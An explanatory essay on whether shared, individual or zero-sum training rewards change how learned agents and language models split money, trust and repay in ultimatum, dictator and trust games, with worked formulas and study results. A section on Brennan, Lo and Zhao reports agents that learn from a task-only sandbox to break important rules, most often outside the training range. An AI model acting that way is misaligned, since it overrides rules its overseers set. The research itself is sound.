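# Does the Reward Structure of Training Shape Fairness and Trust in Learned AI Agents?

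## The games, the reward structures and the question

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote. Economists have begun to test such agents, especially language models, with small money games they first devised for human volunteers. A player divides a sum with a stranger, hands money to a stranger in the hope of getting some back, or decides how much to give back. Fairness here means how an agent divides gains between itself and another player, not equal treatment of demographic groups, which is the word's more common meaning in machine learning.

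Developers who train several agents together must choose how to reward each one. They can reward every agent for what the group earns, reward each for its own earnings, or set up a contest in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Does that choice change how the agents later divide money, trust a partner and repay trust? Or does training only bring out tendencies the agents already had?

### How agents learn

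In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions which brought high rewards become more likely. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, used one of the simplest versions, Q-learning. Each of their agents keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of what every action is worth in every situation, and after each round it revises the entry it has just used:

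new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward, the learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 2, the reward is 3, and the best option in the next situation has an estimated value of 1. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 1), or 2.19.

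This formula has no term for the other player. That player's welfare can affect what the agent learns only if the designer has included it in r, or if treating the other player badly reduces the agent's reward in later rounds.

The other player is often a copy or an earlier version of the agent, an arrangement called self-play. The designer does not have to find other players, and the copies improve as the agent does. However, the agent adapts to players like itself, which may behave very differently from the people or programs it meets later.

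Unlike an agent that starts from random numbers, a language model has already been trained when it begins a game. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, including a good deal about sharing, bargaining and betrayal. In post-training, developers train the network to imitate examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to optimise it either for answers that human raters prefer or for success at tasks. The model therefore has habits before the first round, and any study of what it learned from a game has to account for them.

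### The games, and how people play them

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the proposer offers $3 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $7 and the responder gets $3. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer as little as the rules allow.

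In ultimatum game experiments, however, proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of offers, according to *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) notes that the most common offer is an even split. Most responders refuse offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, which covers meta-analyses of this game and the dictator game. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found in a large set of classroom experiments that responders accept equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

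Refusals make the offers harder to interpret. A proposer who offers $2 and is refused more than half the time earns less than $4 on average, while an even split that the responder accepts is worth $5. A selfish player who had learned how people respond would therefore offer far more than the minimum and would look fair. *Social preferences across different populations* raises the possibility that human proposers may be generous because they fear rejection. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to an agent that has played thousands of rounds for reward.

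In the dictator game, one player has $10 and gives away as much as they like. The recipient can't refuse, so the dictator has no rejection to fear, and a selfish dictator gives nothing. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel in which 64% of dictators give something and the average gift is 28.3% of the sum. That is about twelve percentage points below the average ultimatum offer. The gap gives only a very rough idea of how much of the ultimatum offer is due to caution, because the two averages come from different experiments. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found Engel's results robust with one exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money as well as give it makes no significant difference, but the reanalysis found that it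 does.

The trust game adds a chance to make money together. *Cultures of Kindness*, by Johnson and Mislin, describes the original version, in which both players start with $10 and never learn who the other is. The investor sends any part of the $10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns any part of what arrives. If the investor sends $5, the trustee receives $15. If the trustee then returns $6, the investor ends with $11 and the trustee with $19, so their combined money has grown from $20 to $30. The amount sent is the measure of trust, and the share returned is the measure of trustworthiness. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both stay at $10.

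*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports that across 84 earlier experiments, investors sent 50% of their money on average and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. At those rates trust is barely profitable, since an investor who sends $5 gets back about $5.55. In the paper's own experiment, with 7,236 people in six countries, investors sent 60% and trustees returned 34%. The 34% is not directly comparable with the 37%, because it counts the trustee's own starting money as available to return. A trustee who starts with 10, receives 15 and gives back 6 has returned 40% on the usual measure and 24% on this one.

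The averages also vary widely between studies. Johnson and Mislin list one study in which investors sent 31% and another in which they sent 76%, and they attribute about 40% of the variance in sending, and 30% of the variance in returning, to differences in how experimenters ran the game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), the later and larger version of their meta-analysis, covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that people send different amounts when the partner is simulated, and return different shares when they play both roles. Experiments on software tend to have both features. Human averages are therefore only a rough benchmark for an agent, and comparing two agents under one protocol is more informative than comparing either with people in general.

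Kovacs and colleagues found that giving in the dictator game predicted play in the trust game better than anything else they measured. It accounted for 13% of the variation in what people sent and 10% of the variation in what they returned. People are therefore somewhat consistent across the two games, though dictator-game giving leaves most of the variation in trust-game play unexplained. It would be odd to require more consistency of an AI agent before saying it has a social disposition.

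### Three reward structures

A reward structure is the rule that sets how an agent's training reward depends on its own results and those of other agents. Zheng and colleagues use a simplified trust game that shows the differences between reward structures well. The investor starts with 1 unit and either invests it or keeps it. An invested unit becomes 3 units for the trustee, who starts with nothing and returns either half of them or none.

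Under individual reward, each agent's reward is its own result, in a game where both can gain or both can lose. The rewards are simply the money:

| Individual reward | Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| No investment | 1 | 0 |
| Investment, half returned | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Investment, nothing returned | 0 | 3 |

Under shared reward, every agent gets the group's total. This is the fully cooperative case:

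| Shared reward | Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| No investment | 1 | 1 |
| Investment, half returned | 3 | 3 |
| Investment, nothing returned | 3 | 3 |

Under zero-sum reward, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Some games, chess for instance, have this form already. A designer can impose it on the trust game by rewarding each agent with its own money minus the other's:

| Zero-sum reward | Investor | Trustee |
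|---|---|---|
| No investment | 1 | −1 |
| Investment, half returned | 0 | 0 |
| Investment, nothing returned | −3 | 3 |

The moves and the money are the same under every reward structure. Only the weight w changes in the formula reward = own money + w × the other player's money. The weight is 0 for individual reward, 1 for shared reward and −1 for zero-sum reward, and some designers choose values in between.

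The tables show that a trustee under shared reward earns 3 whether it repays the investor or keeps everything. Training in that game would push the investor towards investing but leave the trustee's honesty to chance. Even before any formal analysis, this gives some reason to doubt that shared reward produces fair and trustworthy agents and zero-sum reward produces mean ones.

### What a change in play can mean

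The first question is whether agents that differ only in the reward structure of their training play differently in ultimatum, trust and dictator games they have never played before. If they do, the second is whether the reward structure created the difference or drew on something that was there before training. There are three possible explanations when an agent becomes more or less generous after training.

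The agent may have learned the best reply to its training partners. The selfish proposer does this when it offers half because people refuse smaller offers. The trustees that Zheng and colleagues trained did the same. Under purely individual reward, they learned to repay because investors they had betrayed stopped investing. A preference for fairness is not needed to explain such behaviour. If the agent's partners begin to accept any offer, or if there is no next round, it no longer has a reason to behave well, and the behaviour should disappear with a little more training.

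Another possibility is that the agent has acquired a disposition, meaning a tendency in social choices that persists across games, partners and wordings, including games it did not train on. An agent that learned to repay in a repeated trust game, and then gives money away in a dictator game, where giving earns it nothing, has carried a tendency from one game to the other. The agent may have learned this tendency only because it was rewarded, but it is still a disposition if it persists where it earns no reward.

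The training may instead have brought out a disposition that the agent already had from earlier training. This is plausible for language models, several of which share generously without any training on games. Araujo and Uhlig gave the proposer's role to six language models and got average offers from 7.5% (GPT-5 mini) to 67.9% (the smaller of two Llama models), with three of the six above the human average of 40%. They suspect that post-training for human approval produced the offers above one half, but they did not compare any model before and after that post-training.

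Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure a prior tendency in 20 language models. They showed a model five past rounds of the trust game, asked it what share the next trustee would return, used the answer to generate five new rounds, and repeated this 30 times. Each pass carries over only a little of the evidence, so in theory the answers drift towards what the model expected at the outset. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, whose mean is 0.372, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast settled lower. The method elicits a forecast of someone else's behaviour, which may differ from what the model would do itself. When GPT-4.1 played as trustee, its elicited distribution predicted its choices only slightly better than the human one did (a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127), which is weak evidence that a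 model's expectations of others match its own behaviour.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

The experiment would start from identical copies of one agent. One copy would train under shared reward, one under individual reward and one under zero-sum reward. All three would play the same game for the same number of rounds, with partners chosen in the same way. A fourth copy would train for as long on a task with no social content, such as arithmetic. Any further training can change a model's behavior, and without this control the experimenters could mistake that change for an effect of the reward structure. They would repeat the experiment several times with different random seeds, since two runs under the same reward structure can produce agents that behave differently.

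Every copy takes the same tests before and after training. The tests have to be held-out games, which the experimenters kept out of the training, and they should include the dictator game and both roles in the ultimatum and trust games. Each test should be a single round with a stranger, so that the prospect of future income can't explain a kind act.

Each test also needs several wordings. The larger Llama model that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered about 92% of a $10 sum when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person. A researcher who had used only one of those prompts would have judged the model either very generous or stingy. Framing also affects people, though less. Cochard and Flage found that players in dictator games leave somewhat more to the other player when splitting a loss than when splitting a gain.

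If the copies played differently only in the game they trained on, they would have learned little more than best replies. The reward structure would have had an effect that carries over to other games if the copies also played differently in the held-out games, the differences held across wordings and in a direction that followed the reward structure, and the arithmetic copy's play did not change.

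That last result would still not show whether training created the tendency or brought out one the model had already learned from text. Shared reward might bring out a cooperative manner, and zero-sum reward a competitive one. The tests before training would help distinguish the two explanations. If a change of wording alone moved the untrained copy as far as training later did, the model could already behave that way, and the simpler explanation is that training selected the behaviour rather than created it. A parallel set of agents that start from random weights would help more. They have read no text, so a disposition that varies with their reward structure and persists in new games must come from training.

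No published study seems to have run this whole design with all three reward structures. Researchers have run parts of it, some with simple agents that had no prior training and some with language models that had already been trained extensively, so an answer has to combine the results of those parts.

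## What theory predicts for each reward structure

If an agent keeps maximising its own money + w × the other player's money in every game it plays, we can derive its play in the ultimatum and trust games with a few lines of algebra. The weight w comes from the agent's training reward: 1 for shared, 0 for individual and −1 for zero-sum. The results differ from what one might expect of "cooperative" and "competitive" agents.

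Economists have used the same form to describe people. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) lets the weight differ from person to person, positive for altruists and negative for spiteful players. Levine estimated the spread of weights from the results of ultimatum experiments and the last round of a centipede experiment, in which two players take turns choosing whether to seize a growing pot or let it grow. In his model, a person's weight also depends on their belief about the opponent's weight, whereas a designer who trains an agent sets the weight directly.

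### Dividing 10

Let s be the offer in an ultimatum game over 10. A responder who accepts gets s and leaves the proposer with 10 − s, so accepting is worth s + w(10 − s). Refusing is worth 0 whatever the weight, because both players get nothing. A responder with a negative weight therefore accepts only if

s ≥ −10w / (1 − w)

The smallest acceptable offer is 5 at w = −1, 3.33 at w = −0.5, and 2 at w = −0.25. An offer of 2 is also about the lowest that most human responders accept. A selfish responder accepts anything above 0. A shared-reward responder accepts an offer of 0 too, since any agreement gives it a reward of 10 and a refusal gives it nothing.

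An accepted offer of s is worth 10 − (1 − w)s to the proposer. When w is below 1, this value falls as s rises, so the proposer offers the least that the responder will accept. Even a proposer with w = 0.9, which weights the responder's money almost as heavily as its own, offers nothing to a responder that would accept nothing. At w = 1, every split is worth 10, so the proposer is indifferent between them.

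A zero-sum responder enforces an equal split, while shared reward leaves the split to chance. But when both players are fully zero-sum (w = −1), they have no reason to reach a deal, because a split of 5 and 5 is worth 0 to each of them, the same as a refusal. This tie disappears if the rivalry is slightly weaker. At w = −0.9, the responder accepts offers of 4.74 or more, and a deal at 4.74 is worth 1 to a proposer with the same weight. The tie also disappears if a selfish proposer faces a zero-sum responder, because the proposer earns 5 from an equal offer and nothing from a lower one.

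### Sending and returning money

Take a trust game with 10 to invest and a multiplier of 3. If the trustee returns a share r of what arrives, each unit sent costs the investor 1, brings back 3r and leaves 3(1 − r) with the trustee. Sending pays if

3r + 3w(1 − r) > 1

An investor who expects nothing back therefore sends money only if w exceeds 1/3. Under shared reward, the investor sends everything. A selfish investor sends money only if it expects the trustee to return more than a third of what it receives, and a zero-sum investor only if it expects more than two thirds. Human trustees return 37% on average, and at that rate an investor with a weight of −0.06 sends nothing.

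The formula is linear, so the investor sends all or nothing. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) proves a version of this for a selfish investor whose trustee repays only some of the time. The investor multiplies the share returned by the probability of repayment and by the multiplier, then sends everything if the result exceeds 1 and nothing if it is below 1. With a multiplier of 3, a trustee who returns half the money half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, so the investor sends nothing. If the trustee returns all of it half the time, the result is 1.5, so the investor sends everything, as the learning agents trained in the paper came to do.

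Each unit the trustee returns costs it 1 and gives the investor 1, which is worth w to the trustee. The trustee therefore returns money only if w exceeds 1, which it doesn't in any of the three reward structures.

The table gives the predictions for a single round when both players have the same weight.

| | Shared (w = 1) | Individual (w = 0) | Zero-sum (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder accepts | Any offer | Any offer above 0 | Offers of 5 or more |
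| Proposer offers | Any split | The smallest possible amount | 5, or less and a refusal |
| Dictator gives | Any amount | Nothing | Nothing |
| Investor sends, expecting nothing back | All 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trustee returns | Any amount | Nothing | Nothing |

Among the choices about giving money away, shared reward requires generosity only from the investor and leaves it optional in the rest.

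### Where an equal offer comes from

A proposer can offer 5 out of goodwill, or because it cares only about money and expects a competitive responder to refuse anything less. If a researcher trained one population under zero-sum reward and another under shared reward, then measured only ultimatum offers within each population, the zero-sum population could easily make more equal offers, but this would not show that competition had made those agents fairer.

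The dictator game removes the fear of refusal. According to the formula, a dictator gives nothing at any weight below 1, so a gift is evidence of goodwill. Keeping everything is much weaker evidence of ill will, because agents with weights of 0.9 and −1 both keep all 10.

The investor's first transfer to a stranger is a more sensitive measure. The money triples, so goodwill shows from a weight of 1/3 instead of 1. But an investor may also send money because it expects repayment. By the rule above, a selfish investor facing the average human trustee should send everything, since it would get back 0.37 × 3 = 1.11 for each unit sent. The cleanest way to rule out this motive is to tell the investor that the trustee can't return anything. The game then becomes a dictator game with a multiplied gift, in which an agent should give once w exceeds 1 divided by the multiplier. An experimenter can raise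 the multiplier step by step, and an agent that starts to give at a multiplier of 4 has a weight of about 0.25. The responder's refusals measure negative weights in the same way.

Refusals are ambiguous too. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with €20 at stake, one with a representative sample of 754 adults in a city and the other with 623 students. Everyone played both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. About 45% of the adults and 19% of the students refused every offer below an equal split. Among those who did, 17% of the adults and 15% of the students gave nothing as dictators. A competitive weight can easily explain this combination, but selfishness can't, because a selfish responder never refuses money.

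But most of the refusers, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students, gave away half as dictators. No single value of w fits both choices. Offers came in steps of €2, and a person who refused €8 out of €20 must have a weight below −0.67, while a person who gives away half must have a weight of at least 1. The formula works for agents whose designers have written w into the reward, but it fails to describe fair-minded people, so it may also fail for an agent that has learned from what people write.

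### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function that can explain both halves of this behaviour. They assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the one with less:

utility = own money − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

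At most one of the two gaps is above zero at any time. The parameter α (unrelated to the learning rate) measures the dislike of being behind, and β measures the dislike of being ahead, where β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α. In terms of the earlier formula, an inequity-averse player who is behind acts as if w were −α/(1 + α) and so wants to lower the other player's payoff, while one who is ahead acts as if w were β/(1 − β) and so wants to raise it.

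In the ultimatum game, the responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 2 out of 10 when α is 1/3 and 3 when α is 0.75, and it stays below 5 however large α becomes. A proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half by choice. With a lower β, the proposer offers only what the responder will accept, so the equal offer remains as ambiguous as before. In the dictator game, a player with β above 0.5 again splits the money equally, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing.

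The same threshold applies to repayment in a trust game where both players start with 10. If the investor sends x, the trustee has 10 + 3x and the investor has 10 − x. Each unit returned lowers the trustee's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so a trustee with β above 0.5 returns two thirds of what it received, and both end with 10 + x. A trustee with a lower β returns nothing. The investor gains x from a fair trustee, but loses x and falls 4x behind with one who returns nothing. Sending is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of meeting a fair trustee exceeds (1 + 4α)/(2 + 4α). This is one half for an investor who doesn't mind being behind, and it rises with α, so investors who strongly dislike being behind have more reason to distrust strangers.

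Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of these parameters from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A responder with those values refuses offers below about 2.4 out of 10, and an investor with that α needs to be about 74% sure that the trustee will reciprocate. Because the mean β is below 0.5, a person with average values would give nothing as a dictator. If the model is right, people who do give must have a β of at least 0.5.

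The linear version of Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, but they cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 60% gave something in between. To account for this, they let the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, so that a dictator gives until the remaining gap is tolerable. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg instead proposes that people become angry at a partner who shows less than a minimum of altruism. He argues that this explains the large number of even splits with more plausible parameter values than Levine's model or Fehr and Schmidt's needs. Human play in these games is therefore compatible with several utility functions, and an agent's play will be too.

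A designer can use the inequity-aversion formula as a training reward in place of a fixed w. Zero-sum reward falls outside the range Fehr and Schmidt considered, because a zero-sum agent is rewarded for being ahead and so has a negative β. They believed that people with a negative β exist but left them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games studied. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who likes being ahead and one who is merely selfish both offer the smallest amount the responder will accept. Ultimatum offers are therefore a poor test of whether zero-sum training has made an agent spiteful or merely left it selfish.

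### How repetition makes trust pay

The predictions so far are for a single round, but training usually has many. In the small trust game, an investment of 1 unit becomes 3 and the trustee returns half or nothing. Suppose the investor keeps investing until the trustee betrays it, then stops for good. A selfish trustee who repays earns 1.5 in every round, which is worth 1.5/(1 − γ) in total with a discount factor γ. Betrayal earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, so repaying is at least as good if γ is 0.5 or more.

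When the trustee can return any share r, the condition for lasting repayment is that γ is at least r. The investor profits if r is above one third. With γ at 0.9, any share from just over one third to nine tenths can therefore last and leave the investor with a profit. Repetition makes trust profitable, but it doesn't determine how much the trustee repays. If both players know which round is last, trust can break down. The trustee has no reason to repay in that round, so the investor has no reason to invest in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before.

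Refusing a low offer can increase a selfish responder's total reward for the same reason. A responder who turns down 2 loses 2 now, but if this leads the proposer to offer 5 in every later round, refusing gives a higher discounted return when γ exceeds 0.4.

Repeating the game does not help under zero-sum reward. One player's gain is the other's loss in every round, so no repayment can leave both better off than if the investor had kept the money. Under shared reward, the investor has no reason to stop investing after a betrayal, since investing still earns the group 3 instead of 1, and the trustee never learns that betrayal is penalised. Of the three reward structures, only individual reward in a repeated game gives the trustee a definite reason to repay.

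### The same reward in training, different behaviour afterwards

All of these predictions assume that the agent maximises the same sum in a new game, but training does not ensure that it will. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does, using only the rewards the agent receives in the situations it meets during training. Two policies that produce the same actions in those situations earn the same reward, however much they differ elsewhere.

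A trustee that has learned to return half in a repeated trust game might halve any money it controls, or it might pay half only to a partner who could otherwise stop investing. In a dictator game over 10, the first policy gives 5 and the second gives nothing. Both earn the same in training, so the utility calculations can't show which one the agent has learned.

The gap is wider in some training games than in others. If every proposer has learned to offer 5, the responder never sees an offer of 2, so its reaction to one still depends on its starting weights or earlier training. Under shared reward, the reward doesn't determine the trustee's choice even in familiar situations.

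Competition can also hide differences in inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt analysed a market in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who may accept the highest. They proved that the responder gets everything whatever the players' values of α and β, because no proposer can prevent an unequal outcome by holding back. When Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries with nine proposers, play reached that result within about six rounds. An agent trained only in such a market would get the same result in equilibrium whether it was selfish or strongly averse to inequality.

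Rewards may also fail to select one outcome for a whole population. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2008), de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls assigned the roles of proposer and responder at random, and they note that any split will be successful if enough agents agree on it. If everyone offers and accepts 3 out of 10, an agent earns 7 as proposer and 3 as responder, for an average of 5, the same as if everyone split equally. The convention that emerges then depends on where the agents started and whom they met. For a language model, the starting point includes everything it learned from text about how people play such games.

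A recent experiment shows how far policies learned in the same environment can diverge. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) trained small neural networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The experiment did not use money games, but it raises the same problem of carrying a habit into a new situation. Each situation had a task value between 0.25 and 3, and the training environment never rewarded breaking an important rule. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method.

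At task values up to 3, the REINFORCE networks never broke an important rule and the prediction networks seldom did. At a task value of 6, which was not used in training, the ordinary prediction networks broke the rule 8% or 9% of the time, and one with an extra input marking the important rules broke it 43% of the time. The REINFORCE networks, which had been the strictest in training, broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on how much past experience the training reused. A perfect record in the training game may therefore be a poor predictor of behavior in a held-out one.

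### Whether the order of training matters

Brennan and colleagues built these experiments around a model of what happens when an agent moves from one environment to another. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same uncertain environment, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the rest, a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. The best policy in this model is to choose each action as often as the environment rewards it, which an agent can learn by counting how often each action is rewarded.

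Suppose that human evaluators never reward breaking a certain rule, while an automated test environment, or sandbox, always does because it rewards only finished tasks. If the counting agent starts with no leaning either way, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of times breaking the rule earned the reward. After 100 encounters with humans and then 100 in the sandbox, the probability is 101/202, or one half. It would be the same if the sandbox came first, because the agent gives all its experience equal weight.

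The order of encounters matters a great deal for an agent that forgets. Brennan and colleagues also considered a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time. However long this learner has spent among humans, seven encounters in the sandbox make it break the rule more than half the time.

Good behaviour also begins to fail well before an agent misbehaves more often than not. The counting agent with 100 human encounters needs 100 sandbox encounters before its chance of breaking the rule on a given decision reaches one half. But if an evaluator checks one decision per encounter, the agent will more likely than not have broken the rule at least once by the twelfth sandbox encounter. Ten times as much human experience delays this point only to about the thirty-seventh. An experimenter who looked only at average behaviour after a change of reward structure could miss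 these early violations.

The small networks behaved much as the model implies. They had about 139 encounters with each situation in the human environment before moving to the sandbox. A prediction network that kept training on its whole history, called replay, broke important rules with a probability of 12% after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. For the prediction networks without replay, the probability was above 97% after three or four. When the sandbox came first, replay preserved the rule-breaking. The network with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after the long human phase, while the one without replay fell below that level within about 30 training steps.

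If reward structures work in the same way, an agent trained without replay, first under shared reward and then under zero-sum reward, should end up competitive, and one trained in the opposite order should end up cooperative. With full replay, the two orders should produce more similar agents. This is a fairly bold extrapolation because the rewarded action in the model does not depend on what the agent does, whereas a partner in a trust game reacts to betrayal.

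Brennan and colleagues have proposed a test on an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The model would face tasks that conflict with a rule. In one phase, its reward would come from human judgments, and in the other, from task completion alone. Separate runs would vary the order and length of the phases and compare training with and without replay. The researchers would also compare reinforcement learning with supervised training to predict the rewarded action. They would then raise the value of the task beyond its training range, count the encounters before the first violation and before the main tendency reverses, and measure how much human feedback it takes to reverse the sandbox's effects.

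The proposal does not vary how one player's reward depends on another's, but a modest change could add this. Shared-reward and zero-sum phases could replace the human and sandbox phases, and the experiment could measure the share of money returned to a stranger instead of the rate of rule-breaking. The versions without replay would be especially informative, because the model predicts that in them the latest reward structure should almost erase the effect of the previous one.

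## Agents trained from scratch on the ultimatum and trust games

An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters and no earlier habits, so any regular pattern in its play must come from the game, its partners and its reward. Researchers have trained such agents on the ultimatum and trust games, nearly always rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. With that reward and a single round, theory predicts that agents will make the smallest possible offer in the ultimatum game and will neither invest nor repay in the trust game. Yet many of the trained agents split money equally and repay investors, and some researchers have concluded that selfish learning is enough to produce fairness.

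### How Q-learners come to split equally

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of Q-learners to divide 1 unit of money repeatedly. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose the minimum it would accept from the same three values. The agents swapped roles every round and kept a separate Q-table for each role. Each table had a row for each of the nine possible combinations of offer and minimum in the previous round. An agent chose at random 1% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate in the current row. The researchers recorded each pair's behaviour after 100 million rounds and averaged the results over 100 pairs.

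The outcome depended on the learning rate α and the discount factor γ. When α was low and γ was high, so that the agents kept most of their past experience and weighted future rewards heavily, nearly all offers and minimums were 0.5. When α and γ were both 0.1, the pairs settled on 0.3. When both were 0.9, play shifted between equal and unequal splits.

The Q-learning update rule explains why γ matters. Suppose a responder that usually accepts 0.3 refuses it once, and the proposer offers 0.5 from then on. The refusal itself earns 0. With γ at 0.9, receiving 0.5 in every later round is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5, while with γ at 0.1 it is worth only 0.56. If the responder's old estimate for refusing was 1 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is:

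γ = 0.9: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.35

γ = 0.1: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.1 × 0.56) = 0.91

The same refusal raises the estimate for a patient agent and lowers it for an impatient one. A high α is also harmful, because a single round can change the estimate too much. With α and γ both at 0.9, the estimate would jump from 1 to 4.15 after one round, and a later bad round could erase most of the gain.

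Play settled in two stages. Over roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the agents dropped the choices that led to failed deals or low rewards. A responder that demanded at least 0.8 seldom got a deal, and a proposer that offered 0.8 kept only 0.2. Some pairs then split equally and others agreed on 0.3 for the responder. In the remaining pairs, the proposer offered 0.5 to a responder that would have taken 0.3, but soon cut its offer. A responder receiving 0.3 would sometimes raise its minimum to 0.5, and the deal would fail. If the proposer then raised its offer, the equal split became stable; otherwise the responder went back to accepting 0.3, and that split became stable.

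Refusing a low offer is worthwhile for the responder if γ is greater than the offer divided by 0.5, assuming that one refusal changes the proposer's behaviour. The threshold is 0.2 for a low offer of 0.1 and 0.9 for a low offer of 0.45. The simulations fit this rule fairly well. With γ at 0.9, almost all play was fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% when it was 0.25, and only about half when it was 0.45.

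These percentages describe a population of pairs. Once a pair had settled on one split, random exploration rarely moved it to the other, so 80% fairness means that about four in five pairs split equally and the rest kept making and accepting low offers. All the pairs had the same reward, game and learning rule, so an experimenter who trained only one pair under each reward structure could easily mistake chance differences between pairs for an effect of the reward.

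Zheng and colleagues also compare their agents with people, and note that the agents rejected offers below 20% about 80% of the time. However, the low offer was fixed within each run, so the rejection rates for different offers come from different pairs of agents. No single agent learned, as many people do, to refuse 20% and accept 40%.

### Learning to trust and repay

The 2023 trust study by Zheng and colleagues used nearly the same method, with agents that alternated roles in the small trust game, where the trustee returns either half of the tripled sum or nothing. Trust declined at first because trustees learned that betrayal paid more than repayment, and investors learned that they were losing money. After about 100 rounds, few investors were left to betray, so betrayal no longer had an advantage. Trustees then began to repay, investors slowly began to invest again, and each change made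 the other more profitable.

Investors eventually trusted a trustee that had chosen repayment in the previous round and kept their money if it had chosen betrayal. When the learning rate (α) was low and the discount factor (γ) was high, agents both invested and repaid more than 60% of the time. More random exploration reduced trust because it caused accidental betrayals, and partners reacted to them.

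The researchers also varied the share that a trustee had to return. Trust appeared only if this share times the multiplier was at least about 1, so that the investor didn't lose money. It broke down when the trustee had to return more than about 80%, whatever the multiplier. This upper limit is weak evidence of anything beyond self-interest, although Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a desire for a fair division. Against an investor who never forgives, a selfish trustee also has an upper limit, which equals the discount factor γ (0.9 in these runs) whatever the multiplier. The trained investors did forgive, so a trustee lost less by betraying them, which should push the limit below 0.9.

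An investor can also learn to trust a trustee that doesn't learn. To test their all-or-nothing theorem, Nobandegani and colleagues trained ten investors for 20,000 rounds each against a trustee that followed a fixed rule. The investors could send any multiple of 10% of their money and learned by Thompson sampling. For each amount, the investor counts how often the trustee has repaid and randomly draws a repayment probability from the range those counts make plausible. It then sends the amount that would earn the most if the draws were correct. The draws for rarely tried amounts vary widely, so the investor keeps testing those amounts until it has clear evidence.

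The investors learned to play as the theorem predicts even when the trustee rewarded larger transfers more than proportionally. In one version, both the share returned and the probability of repayment rose in proportion to the amount sent, and the trustee returned the whole tripled amount half the time after a full transfer. An investor that sent 80% would get back a share of 0.8 with probability 0.4, for an average return of 0.8 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.96 times what it sent. Only transfers of 90% or 100% were profitable, so an agent that tried only small transfers would have learned never to trust the trustee.

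### How much the partner matters

The same research group has shown how strongly a selfish proposer's offers depend on its partner. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) replaced the human responder with a psychological model. The simulated responder compares an offer with what it expected and refuses if it estimates that the offer is worth less. The model represents negative emotions, such as anger or disgust, as a stronger aversion to losses, and positive emotions as a weaker one. Ten proposers used Thompson sampling to learn which multiple of 10% to offer.

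The proposers learned to offer 50% to a responder in a neutral mood, 60% to one in a negative mood and 40% to one in a positive mood. Their reward was the same in all three cases. The agent that offered 60% had learned that its responder was hard to please, though it might look generous if we saw only the offers. The gap of 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest offers came entirely from the partner, so any comparison of reward structures needs the same partners in every condition, or partners that learn in the same way.

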